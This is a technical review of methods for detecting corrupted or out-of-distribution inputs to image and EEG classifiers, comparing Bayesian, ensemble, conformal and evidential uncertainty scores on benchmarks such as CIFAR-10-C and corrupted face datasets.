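An obvious way to measure how far an input is from the training data is how improbable it is under the training distribution. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested this measure on EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. They trained a generative model, which estimates how probable an input is, on clean recordings. Then they filtered the fast fluctuations out of test recordings, which is roughly what blur does to a picture. At the strongest setting, a detector that flagged improbable recordings had an AUROC of 0.016, because the model almost always assigned a higher probability to a filtered recording than to a clean one.

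*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that helps explain this. If $d$ numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian are treated as a picture, the most probable picture is all zeros. But it looks like none of the actual draws, which lie about $\sqrt d$ away from it, or 55 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture. Blur and filtering probably have a similar effect, since they remove fine detail and leave a smoother input.

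Corrupted inputs can therefore be unusual without being improbable. When Bomatter and Gouk flagged recordings whose probability was either unusually high or unusually low, the AUROC at the strongest setting rose to 0.975. At the mildest setting it was only 0.507, so this measure barely distinguished those recordings from clean ones. Li and colleagues also object that what counts as unusual depends on the property one checks. The all-zero picture is at an unusual distance from the centre, but its average value is ordinary.

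Knowing the clean distribution exactly is not enough to build the best detector. In another of their examples, clean inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian centred on 0, and foreign inputs come from one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. Flagging numbers that are improbable under the clean distribution gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also flags clean numbers far below zero. Flagging only large positive numbers gives about 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the foreign inputs lie.

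### Whether models disagree far from the data

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a counterexample with only two possible models, whose predictions differ everywhere. Once the data have ruled out one of them, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even on inputs far from the data. Epistemic uncertainty on such inputs requires many models that fit the data about equally well but disagree elsewhere. Whether a network provides them depends on its architecture and the prior over its weights.

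The premise does hold for one well-known model. A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution directly on functions, and its kernel $k(x,x')$ sets how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. The RBF kernel makes this relation fade with distance, on a scale $l$:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

After one noise-free observation at $x_1$, the variance at a new input $x$ is $1-k(x,x_1)^2$. This is 0 at $x_1$, 0.63 at a distance of $l$ and above 0.999 at $3l$. D'Angelo and Henning describe the uncertainty in such a model as roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, which makes it well suited to detecting inputs far from that data.

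Common neural networks lack this property. With a suitable prior, an infinitely wide network is also a Gaussian process, so D'Angelo and Henning could calculate its uncertainty exactly. They studied networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. The kernel of such a network does not seem to track distance, and the network's uncertainty varies from input to input even without any data. Small networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved much like the infinite ones. In a test on handwritten digits, exact inference gave one clean digit much higher uncertainty than one picture of clothing. They chose extreme cases, so the result shows that the ranking can be wrong but not that it often is.

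Severe corruption may even make models agree again. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and found that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. For a classifier, that constant is close to the class frequencies in the training data. They attribute this drift to features shrinking in the later layers until the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output. The pattern held for corrupted CIFAR-10 images but not for adversarial inputs.

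This is a particular problem for mutual information. If every member of a CIFAR-10 ensemble predicted the constant, a probability of 0.1 for each of the ten classes, total uncertainty would be at its maximum of 3.32 bits. All of it would be aleatoric, and the epistemic part would be zero. Real predictions only approach the constant, so epistemic uncertainty might rise under moderate corruption and fall again under severe corruption. Total uncertainty would then be better for detecting the most corrupted images.

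Disagreement can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the input. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that epistemic uncertainty collapses as networks grow. Kirsch suggests this happens because a large network already acts like an ensemble of smaller ones. Its output would then be a kind of average over many sub-networks, and such averages differ less from one another than the sub-networks do. Kirsch recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting large networks into varied parts.

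### Weights that the training data never use

Handwritten digits in MNIST have black corners. A Bayesian network trained on them therefore has weights that the data say nothing about, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, worked out what happens to those weights. A unit in the first hidden layer computes

$$h=\phi\Big(b+\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

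where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, $b$ is a bias and $\phi$ is the activation. Suppose that pixel $k$ is a "dead pixel", with $x_k=0$ in every training picture. The product $w_kx_k$ is then zero whatever the weight, so $w_k$ has no effect on any training prediction and drops out of the likelihood $p(D\mid w)$. Write $w_{-k}$ for all the other weights. If the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of them, as the usual Gaussian prior does, Bayes' rule gives

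$$p(w\mid D)\ \propto\ \big[\,p(D\mid w_{-k})\,p(w_{-k})\,\big]\;p(w_k)$$

The bracket does not contain $w_k$, so the posterior of $w_k$ is the same as its prior, and training on another million clean digits would not change that.

Ordinary regularised training looks for the single most probable set of weights. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation $\alpha$, it minimises

$$-\log p(D\mid w)+\frac{1}{2\alpha^2}\sum_i w_i^2$$

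Here $w_k$ appears only in the penalty, which is smallest at $w_k=0$. Training shrinks the weight towards zero, so the trained network ignores the pixel.

Now suppose that a corruption sets 100 dead pixels to 0.5. In a network sampled from the posterior, the hidden unit receives an extra input of $0.5\sum_k w_k$. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, which Izmailov and colleagues used in their main experiments, the variance of this extra input is

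$$100\times 0.5^2\times 0.1^2=0.25$$

The standard deviation is therefore 0.5. In the network with regularised training, the extra input is zero. The noise grows in proportion to the pixels' brightness and to the square root of their number, so 400 pixels would give a standard deviation of 1. Each unit in the layer receives independent noise, and the fully connected network that Izmailov and colleagues trained on digits had 256 units in that layer.

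The extra input differs between sampled networks, so their predictions spread out and the mutual information rises, as a detector needs. But the same random input also enters the calculation of the answer. Averaging the sampled networks does not remove its effect, because the activation treats positive and negative noise differently. For example, a ReLU unit that normally receives $-0.3$ outputs 0, but if noise of standard deviation 0.5 is added to its input, its average output becomes about 0.08. Izmailov and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that if the dead pixels become bright enough, the class chosen by a sampled network no longer depends on the rest of the picture. In their experiments, Bayesian networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on many corruptions.

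The conflict comes from nonlinearity. In Bayesian linear regression with a prior centred on zero, the noise cancels in the average, so the prediction stays the same while the uncertainty rises and gives a warning of the corruption.

### Which corruptions trigger the mechanism

Dead pixels are a special case of a result that Izmailov and colleagues prove for any linear relation that all training inputs satisfy. For example, if every training picture is a grey photograph stored in colour, each pixel's red value equals its green value. The network never learns how to weigh the difference between them, so a reddish tint adds noise to its predictions.

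A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image, so the relevant relations are those that all small patches satisfy. Moving a digit leaves its patches almost unchanged, so these relations still hold, but random noise breaks them all. Izmailov and colleagues therefore expected noise to do much more harm than moving the digit, and their results agreed.

Away from the edges of a picture, blur should inject no such noise into the first convolutional layer. A blurred picture is a weighted average of slightly shifted copies of the original, with weights that add up to 1, so if every patch in the original satisfies a linear relation, the averaged patches satisfy it too. This source of disagreement is therefore missing for the blurred cat. Izmailov and colleagues nevertheless describe Bayesian networks as especially vulnerable to blur as well as noise, so something else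 must contribute. One candidate is units in later layers that output zero for every clean picture. Their outgoing weights also keep the prior distribution, and blur might activate them.

Izmailov and colleagues propose the obvious fix, a prior with little variance along the directions that the training data do not use. This prior reduces the injected noise, but by the same calculation it must also reduce the disagreement that the noise would have caused. Deep ensembles behave similarly because their members come from ordinary training. With regularisation, all the members ignore the dead pixels, so they do not disagree about them. Without regularisation, the unused weights stay at their random starting values, which are usually small. Izmailov and colleagues found that smaller starting values made a network more robust to most corruptions.

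An engineer could still use the Bayesian network only as an alarm and take the answers from an ordinary network. Izmailov and colleagues object that a good measure of uncertainty should not indicate near-total ignorance about a slightly noisy picture that is still easy to recognise. That objection is reasonable if the alarm is supposed to predict mistakes, but it hardly matters if the alarm only has to detect noise.

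### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Li and colleagues argue against inferring corruption from a classifier's uncertainty. That uncertainty measures doubt about which of the classifier's labels fits an input, but detecting corruption requires determining whether the input came from a different distribution. They argue that training a network only on its own classes does not require it to learn to make that distinction.

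A classifier can doubt which label fits an image without doubting that the image belongs to a known class, and the reverse is also possible. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. Uncertainty scores separated these clean photographs from pictures of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. In tests of 14 larger models on three collections of unknown classes, a threshold on the highest class probability that accepted 95% of clean pictures also accepted an average of 66.5% of pictures from the unknown classes.

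Measuring distances between features has the same problem. In a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and a distance score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. To test how much a better score could help, Li and colleagues trained a detector directly on features from both clean and foreign pictures. Even with a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the detector's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on difficult unknown classes.

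Most of this evidence concerns unknown classes, so it bears only indirectly on corrupted inputs from known classes. Benchmarks can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) broadly supports the critique but traces the failure on one benchmark to a class that the test counted as unknown even though the model had trained on it. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

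### What more clean data does to epistemic uncertainty

Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited clean training data, the posterior shrinks to a single set of weights and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though foreign inputs still exist. They illustrated this with a network that had to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart, using a Laplace approximation on its last layer. As they added training examples, detection of foreign inputs got worse and approached that of a network with no epistemic uncertainty.

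This seems to contradict the dead-pixel result, where no amount of clean data changes the posterior. A linear model shows how both can be true. Suppose that the training inputs have a mean square of $s^2$ along some principal direction, that the labels have noise variance $\sigma^2$, and that the prior variance is $\alpha^2$. After $n$ examples, the posterior variance of the weight along that direction is

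$$v=\frac{1}{1/\alpha^2+n s^2/\sigma^2}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $s=\sigma$, the variance falls from 0.01 to about 0.0001 after 10,000 examples. With $s=0$, it stays at 0.01 regardless of the number of examples. More clean data therefore reduces uncertainty only along directions that the clean data use. A large clean dataset would make the network less uncertain about a corruption that rearranges familiar features, but a Bayesian network would remain uncertain about one that activates unused weights. Blur that makes a cat look like a dog to the network probably rearranges familiar features.

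### The conflict between detection and invariance

One response is to train the network to be uncertain. Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with an extra penalty that pushed it to give all ten classes equal probability on a separate set of outlier pictures. The penalised network was better at detecting most unknown classes, but its accuracy on shifted pictures of familiar classes, including the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, was more than 10 points lower. They tested only one outlier set and one penalty strength, so the size of the drop may differ in other settings. A drop makes sense, though, because a blurred cat can look more like an outlier than like a sharp cat.

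Li and colleagues add that engineers try to make networks invariant to harmless changes, through the architecture and through training on altered copies of pictures. Suppose they succeed completely for a corruption $c$, so that every member $f_m$ of an ensemble satisfies

$$f_m(c(x))=f_m(x)\quad\text{for every picture }x$$

A perfectly robust classifier makes the same predictions for a clean picture and its corrupted version, so any score computed from those predictions is also the same for both. Such a score detects the corruption with an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance.

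D'Angelo and Henning found the same tension in a one-dimensional problem with periodic data. A Gaussian process with the periodicity built in had about half the test error of one with an RBF kernel (0.014 versus 0.029). But it also extended the pattern confidently in both directions, and its uncertainty no longer showed where the data had been.

Networks used in practice are only partly invariant, so robustness and detection can still improve together. Izmailov and colleagues point out that deep ensembles beat single networks at both. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that basic accuracy generally helps detection, but further gains from sophisticated training do not always help it and can harm it. The conflict between robustness and detection therefore probably matters most for the best classifiers.

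### An alarm only for likely mistakes

Much of the critique matters less if users only want to be alerted to wrong predictions. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that researchers should judge alarms by how well they discard incorrect predictions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) specifies that the alarm should reject an input if the prediction differs from the correct label and accept it otherwise, whether or not the input is out-of-distribution.

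Under this rule, the alarm should not flag a brightened photograph of a cat that the network labels correctly, so invariance no longer counts against the alarm. It can also be right to flag a clean photograph with several objects, because the classifier may well name the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues also found that very good detection of foreign inputs can give a false impression of safety.

The reply does not help with confident errors, because an alarm misses them whether it is meant to detect corruption or mistakes. For example, an alarm that missed the dogs classified as trucks failed at both tasks.

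Bomatter and Gouk's EEG study gives an idea of how much this can matter. Their classifier labelled recordings as normal or abnormal. They mixed clean recordings with an equal number of copies corrupted by changing the sampling rate, then compared two rejection methods. One rejected the classifier's low-confidence predictions, after calibration on clean data. The other used only the generative model, without the classifier, to reject unusual recordings.

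| Recordings rejected | Clean: accepted | Clean: accuracy | Mixed: accepted | Mixed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Low confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Unusual recording | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Either | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Confidence was useful on clean recordings, as one would expect from the reply. On the mixture, however, rejecting low-confidence predictions still let through about five in six wrong answers. Confidence predicted accuracy over most of its range, but not at the very top, where a user would be most inclined to trust the classifier.

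The table also shows a weakness in the rule. The classifier's accuracy on the damaged recordings alone is about 54.5%, little better than chance. If an alarm rejects all of them, the strict rule counts more than half of its alarms as false, because the classifier guessed correctly. Few doctors would want to rely on those guesses. A better target is the probability that an answer is wrong, and by that standard the alarm for unusual recordings did well here, even though it took no account of the classifier. Bomatter and Gouk measured the confidence of a single network, so an ensemble might have caught more of the errors, but only where its members made different errors.

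## Experiments on detecting corrupted images

Theory does not clearly predict how well an uncertainty score separates clean images from corrupted ones, because some corruptions should make networks disagree while others may leave their predictions unchanged.

In 2020, Lee and AlRegib reported that their gradient-based detector beat earlier methods at detecting corrupted inputs by up to 35.7% in AUROC, but they had trained it on examples of unfamiliar images. The main tests from 2026 use scores that need no corrupted images in training, and their results are much weaker.

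### Five networks and eleven corruptions of faces

Inoshita and Ueno (2026) test epistemic uncertainty most directly, in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*. Their networks classify facial expressions in small grey photographs. Ten people had labelled each photograph, each choosing one of eight emotions. The researchers started from DINOv2, a large vision model already trained on unlabelled pictures, and trained five copies further with different random seeds. Then they applied eleven corruptions at five severities to 3,563 test faces. The epistemic score was the mutual information of the five predictions, and the baseline was a single network's confidence, meaning its highest class probability.

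At the highest severity, the epistemic score had an average AUROC of 0.699 over five of the corruptions, compared with 0.663 for plain confidence. It was higher by 0.111 for pixelation, 0.077 for Gaussian noise and 0.034 for blur. The two scores were about equal for brightness, and the epistemic score was lower by 0.042 when a patch covered the centre of the face.

The epistemic score averaged 0.588 over all eleven corruptions, which is not far above chance, and plain confidence averaged 0.547. The epistemic score was higher than plain confidence on nine of the eleven. It did best on impulse noise (0.688) and Gaussian noise (0.657), and it was close to chance on contrast (0.531) and elastic distortion (0.504).

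This comparison is also between five networks and one, so part of the advantage may come simply from having more networks. A second experiment gives an idea of how large that part is. Inoshita and Ueno wanted a system that rejects corrupted faces but keeps clean ones that are ambiguous even to people. On their summary measure, one network's confidence scored 0.396, the total entropy of the ensemble 0.453 and the epistemic score 0.492. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the ensemble, and the rest from separating out the epistemic part.

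All three values are below 0.5. With thresholds set to reject 70% of corrupted faces, the epistemic score kept 18.0% of the ambiguous clean faces and plain confidence kept 9.8%. The paper correctly describes this as a 1.8-fold improvement. But the epistemic score still rejected 82% of the ambiguous clean faces, compared with 70% of the corrupted ones, so it responded more strongly to ambiguity than to corruption.

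Sampling many versions of the last layer on top of one frozen network gave epistemic scores that did not change with corruption, much like the sub-ensemble that could not detect unknown classes. Another experiment trained a small classifier on noise, blur and covered faces to combine several uncertainty scores. When tested on brightness and pixelation, it scored 0.476 on the task of keeping ambiguous faces, compared with 0.431 for the epistemic score alone. Training on known corruptions therefore seems to help somewhat with new ones.

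### All 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C

Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, tested one CIFAR-10 network on all 15 standard corruptions at all five severities. They used conformal prediction, a technique that compares each new prediction with the network's record on clean pictures. It needs a set of $n$ clean pictures with known labels, here 5,000. If the network gives class $y$ a probability of $q_y(x)$ for a new picture $x$, the p-value of that class is

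$$\pi_x(y)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ q_{y_i}(x_i)\le q_y(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where $x_i$ is a clean picture and $y_i$ its correct class. The p-value is high if many clean pictures gave their own correct class no more probability than this, in which case $y$ is still plausible. One of the uncertainty scores in the paper sorts the p-values from largest to smallest, $\alpha_1\ge\alpha_2\ge\dots\ge\alpha_K$, and adds up all but the first:

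$$u(x)=\frac{1}{1-1/K}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\frac{\alpha_j}{j(j-1)}$$

The strongest rival to the top class counts most. The table gives this score's AUROC for five of the corruptions.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Defocus blur | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
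| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fog | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | |

At the lowest severity, four of the five corruptions in the table are indistinguishable from clean pictures. Contrast and blur become easy to detect at the highest severity, but brightness never does. The average over all 75 conditions is 0.689, so the ten corruptions missing from the table, which include all three kinds of noise, must average about 0.73.

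Using the elaborate score instead of plain entropy makes little difference here. Entropy computed from the same network's output averages 0.686. Chau and colleagues also describe their scores as measures of total uncertainty, so these results show how well a network's output indicates corruption but don't isolate the contribution of its epistemic uncertainty.

The same network and score detected unknown classes far better. The AUROC was 0.860 for pictures from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, and 0.926 for pictures of house numbers. For newly collected photographs of the original ten classes, it was 0.602. These results are some evidence that benchmarks of unknown classes overstate how well these alarms would detect corruption.

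Engineers usually use conformal p-values to output a set of plausible classes, and they can treat a larger set as a sign of uncertainty. When Chau and colleagues kept only classes with p-values above 0.10, this more common score detected corruption with an AUROC of 0.414, worse than chance. For some pictures, no class passed the threshold, so the set was empty. An empty set should be a warning, but measuring uncertainty by set size treats it as the most certain output.

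These figures all come from a single trained network, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The test pictures included corrupted copies of some of the 5,000 clean pictures used to compute the p-values.

### Severity, and two scores labelled aleatoric

Two papers on evidential networks report the AUPR for separating clean from corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over 19 corruptions. Random guessing would score 0.5 if the clean and corrupted sets are equally large. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) introduces an evidential network called DAPPr and derives its training objective from possibility theory, where a prediction is as plausible as the best-fitting network that would make it. The density-aware network in the table reduces its evidence when an image's features are unusual.

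| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.564 | 0.619 | 0.659 | 0.699 | 0.750 |
| Standard evidential network | 0.548 | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.659 | 0.702 |
| Density-aware evidential network | 0.579 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| DAPPr | 0.588 | 0.652 | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.797 |

The severity of the corruption affects detection much more than the choice of method. Going from severity 1 to severity 5 raises DAPPr's score by about 0.2, while switching from plain confidence to DAPPr raises the score by between 0.02 and 0.05. The standard evidential network does worse than plain confidence throughout.

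These results are not evidence for epistemic uncertainty specifically, because the score is one minus the highest predicted probability, which Ni and colleagues label aleatoric. They also define an epistemic score, but they use it to detect unknown classes, not corruption. The score they call aleatoric is closer to total uncertainty, because it rises with uncertainty of any kind.

*GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) also reports only an aleatoric score for corruption. Its network has three evidential output layers and learns to be less confident on images with unfamiliar features. Using epistemic scores, it detected house numbers better than the density-aware network did, with an AUPR of 0.926 against 0.855. But on CIFAR-10 images corrupted at severity 2, its AUPR was only 0.594, lower than that of plain confidence. On the corrupted digits of MNIST-C, it did much better than plain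 confidence (0.904 against 0.785) but not as well as the density-aware network (0.924).

These comparisons are not tightly controlled, since both papers report the same CIFAR-10-C figures for older methods and Ni and colleagues took theirs from earlier work. But a method designed to detect unfamiliar features is evidently not always good at detecting corruption. One reason, Mohammed and colleagues suggest, is that a mildly corrupted picture can still contain enough evidence of its class for the network to remain confident.

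### Which corruptions the scores detect

The results for CIFAR-10 objects and for faces agree only in part.

| Family | Objects, total uncertainty | Faces, epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Probably fairly well, judging by the overall average | Fairly well, and better than any other family |
| Blur | Not at all when mild, well when severe | Somewhat better than plain confidence when severe |
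| Weather | Brightness hardly at any severity, fog poorly unless dense | Brightness no better than plain confidence |
| Digital | Contrast well only when severe, elastic distortion moderately | Contrast poorly, elastic distortion not at all, pixelation much better than plain confidence |

The brightness result is the easiest to explain, because ordinary photographs vary a lot in brightness and a brightened picture still looks like many of the training pictures. Noise adds fine grain to every part of a picture, and clean photographs contain little of that. Elastic distortion moves parts of a face slightly, which may resemble the normal variation between faces. This last explanation is a guess, and it has to account for why elastic distortion was the easiest of the five corruptions to detect on objects at low severity.

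The theory of unused weights probably does not explain the result on faces, even though it predicts that noise should be easy to detect. All five networks started from the same pretrained weights, so any weights that further training left alone stayed nearly identical across the networks and could not cause disagreement. The disagreement about noisy faces must come mostly from weights that the further training changed.

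Severity levels are not comparable between corruptions. At severity 5, the contrast corruption removes most of what is visible in a picture, whereas a picture with the brightness corruption is usually still easy to recognise. Part of the pattern may therefore come from how much damage the benchmark's designers chose to do with each corruption.

In the results on faces, the epistemic score improved on plain confidence more for Gaussian noise than for blur. This does not fit well with *TCUQ* (2025), a paper about detecting falling accuracy on very small devices. *TCUQ* describes noise as causing mainly aleatoric uncertainty and blur as causing more epistemic uncertainty. A proper test would compare aleatoric and epistemic scores separately for each corruption.

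### Aleatoric against epistemic scores

If the split worked as intended, the epistemic score should detect corruption much better than the aleatoric score. On the corrupted faces, the epistemic score averaged 0.599 and the aleatoric score 0.587. It is unclear from the paper which corruptions these averages cover, but they cannot be the same as for the 0.588 above. For comparison, the table also lists AUROCs on unknown classes for three versions of the network from Mohammed and colleagues.

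| Test | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Faces: corrupted or clean | 0.587 | 0.599 |
| Faces: people disagree or agree | 0.897 | 0.861 |
| One evidential output layer: house numbers | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| One evidential output layer: CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.836 |
| Three output layers: house numbers | 0.931 | 0.813 |
| Three output layers: CIFAR-100 | 0.840 | 0.746 |
| Full GEM-FI: house numbers | 0.937 | 0.951 |
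| Full GEM-FI: CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.891 |

The epistemic score is not clearly better in any of these tests, and it is clearly worse in several. It also predicts human disagreement about faces nearly as well as the aleatoric score, although that disagreement is a standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. Larger comparisons give similar results. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found none that gave separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. According to *Position* (2025), which argues for rethinking uncertainty in language-model agents, aleatoric scores detect out-of-distribution inputs about as well as epistemic ones.

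The two scores often rank pictures in nearly the same order. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which their rank correlation on CIFAR-10 was at least 0.88 for a group of methods. The paper also gives a correlation of 0.985 for a pretrained model but only 0.312 for one trained from scratch, so pretraining may strengthen the correlation. That would be a practical problem, since engineers now start most vision systems from pretrained models.

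A small calculation shows one way the scores become linked. Suppose two networks choose between "cat" and "dog", and their raw scores for "cat", before conversion to probabilities, always differ by 1.

| Raw scores | Probabilities of "cat" | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and 5.5 | 0.989 and 0.996 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.378 and 0.622 | 0.956 | 0.044 |

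The networks differ by the same amount in both rows, but the epistemic score is more than thirty times higher in the second row. A blur that makes both networks less sure of "cat" therefore raises the epistemic score even if the networks differ by no more than before.

The link can reverse if severe corruption drives every network towards the same undecided prediction. With $K$ classes and $M$ networks, the mutual information $I$ obeys

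$$I\ \le\ \min\big(\log_2 M,\ \log_2 K-A\big)$$

where $A$ is the average entropy of the individual predictions. Five networks and eight emotions allow at most 2.32 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If each network's prediction already has an entropy of 2.5 bits, at most 0.5 bits remain. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies which combinations of the two kinds a finite set of networks can produce, and connects these limits to the collapse of epistemic uncertainty.

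An engineer who wants to detect corrupted images should probably compare both scores, and total uncertainty, on the kinds of corruption that matter. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) also warns that the score that performs best on a task may not be the one recommended on theoretical grounds.

### Whether missed corruptions do harm

Failing to detect brightened images matters little if the network still classifies them correctly. Some evidence suggests that it does, since brightening barely reduced accuracy on MNIST-C, and brightness is also the corruption that the detection scores miss most consistently on CIFAR-10. The network's confidence seems to hardly change when images are slightly brightened, so either its accuracy has also hardly changed or it has become overconfident. The detection scores cannot distinguish these cases, and none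 of the detection studies above reports accuracy for each corruption alongside the scores.

The results on faces suggest that undetected corruption still reduces accuracy. At the highest severity, a single network's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 60.8%, while its confidence detected the corruption with an AUROC of 0.663. If the scores of clean and corrupted faces follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of clean faces catches about 15% of corrupted ones. The network misclassifies about 39 of every 100 corrupted faces. Even if all 15 flagged faces are among those 39, it misclassifies 24 of the remaining 85, an error rate of 28%, compared with 15% on clean faces.

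Inoshita and Ueno also tested their ensemble on RAF-DB, a different collection of faces. Its accuracy was about 71%, compared with 85.7% on the original test faces, yet the epistemic score barely separated the two collections (AUROC 0.538). They consider this desirable because they see the shift as harmless, so a detector should not flag it. The two collections do differ less, by one statistical measure, than clean faces differ from noisy ones. But a drop of 15 percentage points is not harmless unless most of it comes from the way people labelled RAF-DB.

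The epistemic score may not be the best choice for catching mistakes. In selective prediction on faces, plain confidence (area under the error curve 0.073) left fewer errors among the accepted pictures than the epistemic score (0.086).

### When corruption is rare

Even a good alarm gives mostly false alarms when corruption is rare. Imagine one that catches 80% of corrupted pictures and goes off on 5% of clean ones, in a system where 1% of pictures are corrupted. Out of 10,000 pictures:

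| | Pictures | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 100 | 80 |
| Clean | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are real, or 14%. Someone who checks them all looks at six clean pictures for every corrupted one.

That alarm is also far better than those in the experiments. If the uncertainty scores of clean and corrupted pictures follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of corrupted pictures at a false-alarm rate of 5% requires an AUROC of about 0.96, higher than for any corruption in the tables above. At an AUROC of 0.69, the average over CIFAR-10-C, the alarm would catch only about 17% of corrupted pictures at the same false-alarm rate, and 17 out of 512 alarms, or about 3%, would be real.

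Corruption is much easier to detect when it affects many pictures in a row. A dirty lens or a failing sensor affects every picture from the same camera, so engineers can average the scores of many pictures. For moderate fog, the AUROC is 0.55 for single pictures. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it rises to about 0.90 for averages over 100 pictures and 0.99 for averages over 400, provided that the scores are independent. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) applies this idea to CIFAR-10-C. Its monitor learns the normal range of a network's entropy from at most 50 clean pictures, then checks a stream of up to 5,000 corrupted ones.

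Monitoring the average entropy of a stream of pictures can reveal that a camera has a problem, but not which pictures are bad. It can also raise false alarms. If a camera that used to film mostly cars starts to film mostly cats, and cats are harder for the network to classify, the average entropy rises even though every picture is sharp.

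## Experiments on staying accurate when images are corrupted

Most methods that use uncertainty to improve a classifier's answers average several predictions. For a blurred photo of a cat, the answer is the mean of the probabilities from all members of an ensemble, or from all samples from a Bayesian posterior.

Some effects of averaging follow from arithmetic alone. If $p_m$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to the correct class, then

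$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big)\ \le\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\big(-\log p_m\big)$$

so the mean prediction never has a worse negative log-likelihood than its members have on average. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their scores are 0.11 and 2.30, with an average of 1.20, while the mean prediction of 0.5 scores 0.69. Averaging also never raises confidence, because the highest probability in the mean is at most the average of the members' highest probabilities. This improves calibration if the members are overconfident, and worsens it if their confidence is already right or too low.

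These facts do not guarantee better accuracy, and they only compare the average with its own members. If every member does badly on blurred pictures, the average can do worse than a single network trained differently.

### Ensembles on 80 corrupted test sets

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 16 types of corruption at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption intensified. The methods they compared had similarly small calibration errors at low intensities, but at high intensities an ensemble of ten networks was the most accurate and had the smallest calibration error.

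Temperature scaling, which fits a single number on clean pictures, kept the network well calibrated only under mild corruption. Calibration error grew considerably at higher intensities, though it stayed lower than an untreated network's. This is unsurprising, since a correction fitted to clean pictures need not suit pictures on which the network makes several times as many mistakes.

An ensemble of ten networks also has ten times as many weights as one network, which might explain its advantage. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks and in networks with dropout. This did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy corruption. Ensembles kept improving up to 50 members, but five members were enough for most of the gain.

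### More exact Bayesian averaging

Izmailov and colleagues report that a Bayesian ResNet sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was less accurate on corrupted images than a single ordinary network. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 pictures, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. This is evidence against the idea that ensembles help because they approximate the Bayesian posterior, since a better approximation should then help more. The Bayesian network was more than five percentage points better on clean pictures, so a test on clean data alone would have favoured the method that did worse on the pixelated ones.

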